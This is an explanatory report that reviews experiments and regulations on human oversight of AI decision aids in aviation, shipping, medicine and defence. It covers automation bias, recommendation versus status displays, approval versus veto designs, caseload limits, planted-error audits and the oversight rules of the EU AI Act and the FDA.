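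Later experiments show more clearly how much time people need to answer before seeing the AI's advice. In the alien task, doing so made people under time pressure less likely to follow wrong or inferior advice, but each case took them about a third longer. The luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey also suggest that late advice can protect people from some effects of time pressure. But an officer with ten seconds to avoid a collision may not have time to decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

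Having people answer before they see an AI's recommendation does not guarantee that their final decision will be independent of it. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), 180 online participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. They looked at six charts of the planned descent, gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular kinds of weather.

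Some participants also saw information about the weather and other conditions, some saw a sentence explaining the AI's recommendation, and some saw both. All three groups got about 80% of final decisions right, compared with 70% for participants who saw neither. But even with this help, participants' final decisions agreed with roughly 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations. Some participants may have made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

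Participants changed their answers to match the AI's more often when shown the explanation alone than when shown the information about conditions. Yet when the AI was wrong, the explanation cited charts that contradicted the recommendation or were ambiguous, so a careful reader could have used it to find the error.

Participants who saw the conditions were also better at identifying when the AI failed, partly because the failures depended on the weather, which the other participants could not see. The result is still useful to designers because information about the situation can reveal a weakness that is missing from the aid's own explanation. However, Srivastava and Feigh set no time limit. They also took the data for two of the four groups from earlier experiments, so differences between the groups may not come only from the displays.

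Professional crews already use a version of this method without AI. One airline captain told Zhang and colleagues that he avoids giving his opinion before the first officer has spoken, because otherwise the first officer may simply agree. Some other pilots in the study suggested that software should show its recommendation only after they had decided. This makes it more plausible that pilots would tolerate answering first, at least when they have a few minutes to decide.

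### A fact, a warning or a recommendation

An aid that describes a problem without recommending an action leaves more of the decision to the operator. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder included in the lumberjack meta-analysis, tested both kinds of aid with 27 pilots. Nine had a display showing the aircraft's icing status, nine had one showing the action to take, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches.

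Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than pilots without an aid, especially if the display recommended an action or the icing was unfamiliar. The researchers concluded that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The groups were small, but the experiment tested how professionals handled wrong information in flight, so it is more relevant to operational work than most comparisons that used students.

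Zhang and colleagues tested 32 professional pilots, who had a median of 2,500 flight hours, in a related comparison. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tool for choosing another airport when a flight can't reach its destination. All four versions showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel.

Pilots worked through three scenarios in a flight simulator. In the last, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the versions of the tool that gave recommendations ranked Hanover first. Hanover was close and had good transport links to Hamburg, but many other flights would also divert there, which the tool did not take into account. The researchers had told pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, and counted them as overreliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

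| Version of the tool | Before the emergency | During the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | Not available | Facts about each airport | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Not available | Up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | Highlights of possible problems at airports | Highlights suited to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | Highlights of possible problems at airports | Up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

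The recommendations clearly influenced the pilots. Seven of the eight who had only the table chose Berlin, which the AI did not recommend, but none of those who had only the recommendations did. The list narrowed their choice even though it offered up to three airports.

The continuous hints were meant to help pilots prepare for an emergency and reason from the situation to a decision, instead of starting with the AI's answer and looking for problems with it. The results are consistent with this, but the groups were too small to establish it. Even if hints made no difference to pilots who also had recommendations, chance would produce a gap as large as six against three about 30% of the time.

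The hints could also mislead. The tool highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots with only the table barely mentioned the wet runways, while some who saw the red highlights found them hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. Colours and warnings can therefore steer a decision even when the tool makes no recommendation.

Some pilots edited the AI's criteria until it recommended the airport they already preferred, then treated the recommendation as confirmation. Such agreement is weak evidence, because the pilot has adjusted the AI to produce it. Editing the criteria was more useful to a pilot who could not get the AI to recommend his preferred airport, because this made him reconsider.

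The AI shortened decision time most clearly after an engine failure, when pilots with any version of it decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with only the table. In the most urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the statistical evidence for this difference was borderline. Many pilots had already settled on Casablanca in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan.

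The study therefore included professionals, a flawed recommendation and time pressure, but never all three at once. The flawed recommendation, Hanover, came in the least urgent scenario. In the most urgent one, all but one pilot chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who saw only the table, so the results can't show whether the AI led anyone to a worse choice. The pilots also worked alone, without the colleague who would normally be there to question their choice.

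### Attention or action

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether an accurate recommendation can do harm later. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it indicated that the moment was important but did not recommend a move, and in the rest they played without help.

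Recommended moves and warnings both improved results compared with no help. Recommended moves gave the greater immediate benefit, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Players who received only a warning thought more carefully at the time and played better afterwards. Expert players gained more than 70% as much from warnings as from recommended moves, while less experienced players gained less.

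Poulidis and colleagues think that following a recommendation interrupted players' thinking and left them less prepared. The positions may also have contributed, because a strong move can lead to a position that the player would not have chosen and doesn't know how to handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) proposes recommending moves that the player is likely to follow up well, instead of assuming perfect play afterwards, and includes an experiment with 20 club players.

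A ship's officer could face a similar problem. A route through a narrow strait may be best for a crew that makes every later turn correctly, but a longer route may be safer for a crew that has never sailed there. A study that ends when the officer accepts or rejects the first turn will miss any trouble later in the strait.

The chess AI was almost always right about the best move, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch its errors. A warning is also useful only if the aid can detect a critical moment. In work where most serious errors come from situations the aid fails to detect, operators who wait for a warning may monitor everything else less closely.

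A system used in pathology may offer a way to reduce that risk. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Lindvall and colleagues that directs pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumour, without showing the AI's diagnosis. The designers set it to flag too many areas instead of too few, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in the flagged areas can be fairly confident that there is none in the rest of the image. Checking all these areas takes longer than checking a few likely ones, and the method works only if the system rarely misses a tumour.

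### When there is no time for an explanation

Bumann (2024) argues in *Captains don't navigate with a keyboard* that the usual design principles for explainable AI apply only partly to *naturalistic decision-making*, the way people decide in real working conditions, often under high time pressure. This conclusion comes from a two-year project to develop an AI decision aid for ship navigation. An aid that fully explains its reasoning may overload the navigator.

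In an experiment, 34 navigators took longer to understand a system's decision when the display included its reasons. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) similarly proposes that a recommendation, a brief reason, the system's confidence and the next action may be more useful to combat pilots than an exhaustive explanation. The proposal is reasonable, but a short explanation can leave out a fact that would reveal an error.

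The pilots' questions in the diversion study suggest which facts to keep. Only three pilots asked why the AI had made a particular recommendation, while 17 asked what its evaluations included. For example, they asked whether the flying time covered the approach and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. A small note could answer such questions without describing how the AI works. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest value was its quick overview of relevant information, which the version without AI also provided.

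Bumann also concluded that an aid does not need to account for every feature of the environment to be useful. This is true of the diversion tool, which helped even though it ignored traffic. But most pilots who were given recommendations alone overlooked the traffic, even though they knew the tool considered only what was in the table. A reminder to check traffic might have been more useful here than an explanation of the AI's ranking.

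Operators can also read some explanations before they need them. An officer who studies the software's assumptions at the start of a watch will have less to read when a storm changes direction. Preparation helped the pilots with the medical emergency but was less useful after the engine failure. They spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved far enough that they had to reassess the airports.

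| Feature | Claimed benefit | Strongest test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and predictions | People understand advice faster and judge it better | Licensed nuclear operators in a simulator, in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues | Separate displays reduced checking, and students' acceptance of good advice rose more than their detection of errors |
| Contrastive explanations | People see why the aid prefers one manoeuvre to another | Four marine officers and four recorded encounters, in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* | No measure of performance and no real time pressure |
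| Confidence | People know which advice to doubt | Thirty instructor pilots in simulated icing, by McGuirl and Sarter | Many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice |
| Answering before seeing the advice | People form an independent judgement | Online participants in the alien task, with and without clocks | It takes longer, and the participants were not professionals |
| Status instead of a recommended action | Wrong information does less harm | Twenty-seven pilots in simulated icing, in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* | Nine pilots per group, and wrong status information still did harm |
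| Continuous hints before an emergency | People prepare their own options | Thirty-two professional pilots, by Zhang and colleagues | Small groups, and the flawed recommendation came when time was not short |
| Warnings without a recommended action | People think for themselves and stay prepared | About 300 chess players, by Poulidis and colleagues | The AI was almost always right, and warnings helped novices less |

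## Time, workload, authority, training and testing

Even a good display can't help an officer who has no time to read it or no authority to order a turn. Designers and employers largely determine that time and authority before the system gives its first recommendation. Some of their options are supported by experiments or years of operation, others only by argument.

### Approval or veto

Some systems act only after a person approves, a design researchers call *management by consent*. Under *management by exception*, the system announces an action and carries it out unless someone vetoes it in time. The choice matters most when the operator responds too late, because the system will then have acted under management by exception but not under management by consent.

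| If the operator is late | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system waits for approval | A useful action doesn't happen | A harmful action doesn't happen |
| The system acts unless vetoed | A useful action happens | A harmful action happens |
| The system takes a holding action, such as slowing down | The useful action comes late | The operator has more time to stop the harmful one |

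Let N be the cost of failing to act on right advice, W the cost of acting on wrong advice, and r the aid's reliability. An unanswered recommendation costs r × N on average if the system waits, and (1 − r) × W if it acts. Waiting is better when

W > N × r / (1 − r)

If an aid is right 90% of the time, waiting is justified only if a wrong action would do more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. If it is right 99% of the time, the harm must be more than 99 times as great. The relevant figure is the aid's accuracy on recommendations that go unanswered, which may be below its average because operators are most likely to be late when several things go wrong at once.

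A holding action, such as slowing down, is best when its expected loss is lower than that of either waiting or acting. If r is 0.9, N is 10 and W is 200, the expected loss is 9 for waiting and 20 for acting, so slowing down is best if its expected loss is 3. A vessel in a calm harbour can stop, as in the trial by Christensen and colleagues, but an aircraft can't, and a ship that stops in a hurricane may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

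The operational evidence for letting a system act by default comes from a narrow case. Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have carried software that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, unless the pilot overrides it. It has saved at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The case for acting by default is strong here because the pilot's life depends on the pull-up, while a mistaken one usually only spoils a manoeuvre.

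The experimental evidence is thinner and leans towards approval. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), 12 people supervised one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft. Approval had some clear performance advantages over veto and manual control.

But an approval step doesn't guarantee a check. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. Each contained a conflict, either within the air traffic controller's instructions or between those instructions and the automation's next actions. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed. Requiring approval therefore protects against an operator's failure to respond, but much less against a hurried response.

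### How many cases one person can oversee

Suppose a drone can fly for nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute of an operator's time. In the simplest model, the number of drones one operator can supervise is the time each can fly alone (NT) divided by the time it needs from the operator (IT), plus one. Here that is 9 / 1 + 1 = 10.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting (WT):

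number of drones = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If drones wait an average of two minutes for attention, one operator can supervise four instead of ten. A drone waits because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to switch, or hasn't noticed it needs help. In simulations, waiting cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Even with a veto design, which should shorten queues, the number fell by 36%.

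The formula uses averages, but problems often occur at the same time. If one storm threatens ten ships, and a supervisor ashore needs five minutes to check each new route, the last ship waits 45 minutes before its check begins. A company that bases its limit on the average workload will exceed it when oversight matters most.

Some regulators already set limits for similar work. In the United States, one person may examine at most 100 slides of cells for signs of cancer in 24 hours. The laboratory must set each person's own limit within that maximum and reassess it at least every six months. This shows that a regulator can write and enforce a limit on checking, but not that 100 is the right number.

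*From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that hospitals using AI set acceptable rates of alerts, errors and delays in advance and test them locally, because these rates depend on staffing and on what happens after an alert. By this reasoning, an alert threshold that suits a ward with six nurses may be wrong for the same ward at night with three. The proposal gives no universal numbers, and nobody has yet validated it in a working hospital.

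Reducing the number of cases won't help if the work makes people stop paying attention. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops recorded how participants experienced the task, not how many errors they caught. They therefore support the argument that oversight should be engaging work, but don't show that engaging work makes people more accurate.

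### The power to say no

An effective overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, according to Gaube and colleagues. The second mate on El Faro lacked the authority. Faas and colleagues adopt a definition by Sterz and colleagues under which an overseer also needs control over their own actions, which someone who is exhausted, for example, may not have.

Under SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, a shipowner may not prevent a ship's master from taking a decision that the master judges necessary for safety. This protects a master who leaves the company's recommended route, but not a mate who disagrees with the master.

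Permission to stop may also have little effect if continuing usually works. Airlines generally require pilots to abandon an approach if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable near the runway, and many promise not to blame them for doing so. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. No decision aid recommended that these crews land, but their behavior is evidence from everyday operations that people can leave a right to override unused. Protecting people who override an aid is still sensible, given how mock jurors judged radiologists who did so, but its effect on oversight is untested.

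Employers can also add a second reviewer. Suppose one reviewer rejects 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. If two such reviewers work independently and either can stop the action, they stop 84% of wrong advice (1 − 0.4²) and 19% of right advice (1 − 0.9²). If the second always agrees with the first, the rates stay at 60% and 10%.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person student crews followed wrong automated advice as often as people working alone, and missed as many problems when the automation raised no alarm. A later study found that two-person crews of professional pilots also made such errors. These crews shared a cockpit and could influence each other, whereas the two readers in English breast screening judge each mammogram separately. If that difference matters, a hospital should hide the first reader's opinion, and ideally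 the AI's, from the second reader until both readers have decided.

### Practice with an aid that fails

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check a decision aid's advice more after seeing the aid fail. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some had only learned in training that the software could be wrong, and others had seen it make wrong diagnoses. The researchers recorded which readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

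Participants who had seen failures during training checked significantly more of the relevant readings. The researchers concluded that this training reduces the risk of incomplete checking but does not eliminate it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people who followed wrong advice had sometimes looked at the readings that contradicted it, but either discounted them or failed to take them in. Training an officer to open the latest advisory therefore won't help if the officer then reads it as confirming the route.

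Teaching people about automation bias also has a limited effect. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, such training made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss a problem when the automation raised no alarm. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show automation bias and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Employers should therefore treat training as one way to reduce errors, and assume that errors will continue when they decide how many cases a person can supervise.

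Short refreshers may help the effect last. In laboratory searches for rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people brief practice periods when targets were common and every answer received feedback. People then remained more willing to report targets in later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback. A shipping company could similarly begin a night watch with ten minutes of practice on routes that contain frequent errors, though nobody knows whether the effect would last until morning.

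People who oversee software also need to keep the skills it replaces. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

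Oversight depends more on that kind of thinking than on manual skill. For a ship's officer, the equivalent practice would be planning a route without the software, as well as steering. Working without an aid can deprive patients or crews of its benefits, but radiologists could avoid this by reading some mammograms alone, then looking at the AI's result before making a final decision.

### Testing people and the aid together

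In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment that tested the assumption that competent nurses and an accurate AI will work well together. They had published the experiment a month earlier in npj Digital Medicine. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

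The researchers compared four set-ups: no AI, a predicted percentage chance of the patient needing emergency attention, a display of vital signs on which the AI had highlighted relevant data, and both together. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Adding the highlighted data to the predictions made no significant difference. The highlighted data alone had a similar but weaker effect than the predictions.

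If the score is the gap between participants' concern for the two kinds of patient, a fall of more than 100% means they worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger. Participants without AI handled these cases easily, so testing the nurses and the AI separately would have suggested that each could compensate for the other's weaknesses.

An average would have hidden the harm from misleading predictions. If every case brought either a 60% gain or a 108% loss, the midpoints of the two ranges, and 5% of predictions were misleading, the average would still be a gain of about 52% (0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108). It would turn negative only if more than about 36% of predictions were misleading. Morey and colleagues therefore want organisations to test people and AI together before deployment, on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and to report the results for each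 kind separately.

The experiment is good evidence that misleading predictions can make people get judgements wrong that they would otherwise get right. It is weaker evidence about experienced nurses, since only 12 took part, and participants rated patients from records instead of treating them on a ward. The experiment used the most misleading cases, so it shows how bad the AI's influence can be but not how often it is that bad.

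Morey and colleagues report that organisations have used such tests to decide whether to accept, reject or keep investing in a technology. It is unknown whether organisations that test this way have fewer accidents. The tests are slower and more expensive than running the AI alone on stored data, and the researchers are building software to make them easier. They also warn against patching each failure, because no test covers every situation, and suggest helping people recognise and recover from unexpected errors.

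### Planted errors and override records

A test before purchase can't show how people will check the aid a year later. Airports keep testing screeners on the job by having X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. The screener then learns that it was a test, and supervisors can measure how often screeners notice the inserted weapons without waiting for a real one.

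A shipping company could plant wrong routes in the same way. If 20 officers each receive one a month and reject 60% overall, after a year the company will know the true rate to within about six percentage points. The margin for one officer with 12 tests is about 28 points, so the results are much better for judging the company's arrangements than for ranking officers.

Planting errors in a decision aid is riskier than adding a test picture to an airport X-ray image, because someone might act on the advice. The software has to reveal the test before the officer acts, which rules out planting errors when the officer has only seconds. Frequent planted errors might also make officers reject good advice. Support for planted errors comes from operational use in airport security, but only from argument for routing software. For nursing, *NAIL-G* (2026) similarly suggests auditing how many AI-related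 errors staff detect in simulated or real notes, and recording what share of AI recommendations they independently verify.

Employers can also measure how often people override the aid, but the rate means little by itself. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 prescription alerts and judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

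| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| All alerts | 53% | 53% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A manager who saw only the override rates would have treated the two as the same problem, although the allergy alerts needed better software and the kidney alerts needed more attention from prescribers.

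Override records also leave out the wrong advice that people accepted. To find it, someone has to review a sample of accepted recommendations. US laboratories already do this with cervical smears, where a second person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases the first judged normal.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias. At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with possible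 exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

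| Use | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch and patient triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | From 2 August 2028, possibly with limits where medical law already gives equal protection |
| Marine equipment | Not directly |
| Civil unmanned aircraft | Not directly, but future aviation rules must take its requirements into account |
| AI used only for military purposes | No |

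The last three rows follow from *Article 2* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which excludes purely military systems and applies only a few of the Act's articles to products in Section B of Annex I. That section covers marine equipment and, according to Mishcon de Reya, unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment. The Act's human oversight rule therefore has little direct force on a ship's bridge.

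Article 14 sets no minimum checking time, maximum caseload or required rate of error detection. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The training experiment supports part of this criticism, since knowing about the bias did not help people notice what the automation had missed. Employers also have duties. The 2026 changes softened the general duty to teach staff about AI, but Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems still face specific competence and training requirements.

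US medical rules address time more directly. A 2016 law exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition because professionals are unlikely to have enough time for that review. Such software therefore remains a medical device that the agency can regulate.

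In effect, the FDA applies the time budget by regulating software when a person can't check its output in time. It also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The experimental evidence is too mixed to support so firm a claim, but the FDA's conclusion depends only on the fact that checking takes time. The FDA regulates software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, but the exact boundary is less clear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical".

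The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and clear procedures for switching systems on and off. Some systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need. Operators of these exempt systems can intervene to veto an action but do not have to approve it first, since waiting for approval could be fatal.

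The directive leaves "appropriate" to judgement, and it governs weapons, not software that only recommends targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people work on targets in parallel, so this average isn't the time spent considering each target, but the directive sets no numerical standard for judging whether the checks were adequate.

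### When a required check protects a weak system

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, that person can be blamed for a system someone else chose. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

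One reply is that a badly specified requirement should be specified better. A rule could set the time available for each check, the maximum caseload and the share of planted errors that people must catch. The nurse experiment shows that researchers can measure how people perform when an AI misleads them, and airports show that employers can keep measuring performance while a system is in use. Under such a rule, an agency whose staff caught 5% of planted errors could no longer claim that having them there was a safeguard.

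Green already accepts much of this reply. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. How much a good measurement can settle remains in dispute. A short test may overstate how well people check after years of routine, and a vendor can plant errors that are easy to catch. Some objections also have nothing to do with error rates. Citizens may think an algorithm shouldn't decide who gets a benefit or who goes to jail, even if a reviewer catches 90% of its mistakes.

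The reply is stronger for routing software or a sepsis alert, where people mostly agree on the goal. But it works only if an organization will reject a system if people oversee it poorly in testing. A hospital that finds its nurses can't catch an AI's misleading predictions has to be willing to restrict the AI to cases where it is reliable, or not use it, even after paying for it.
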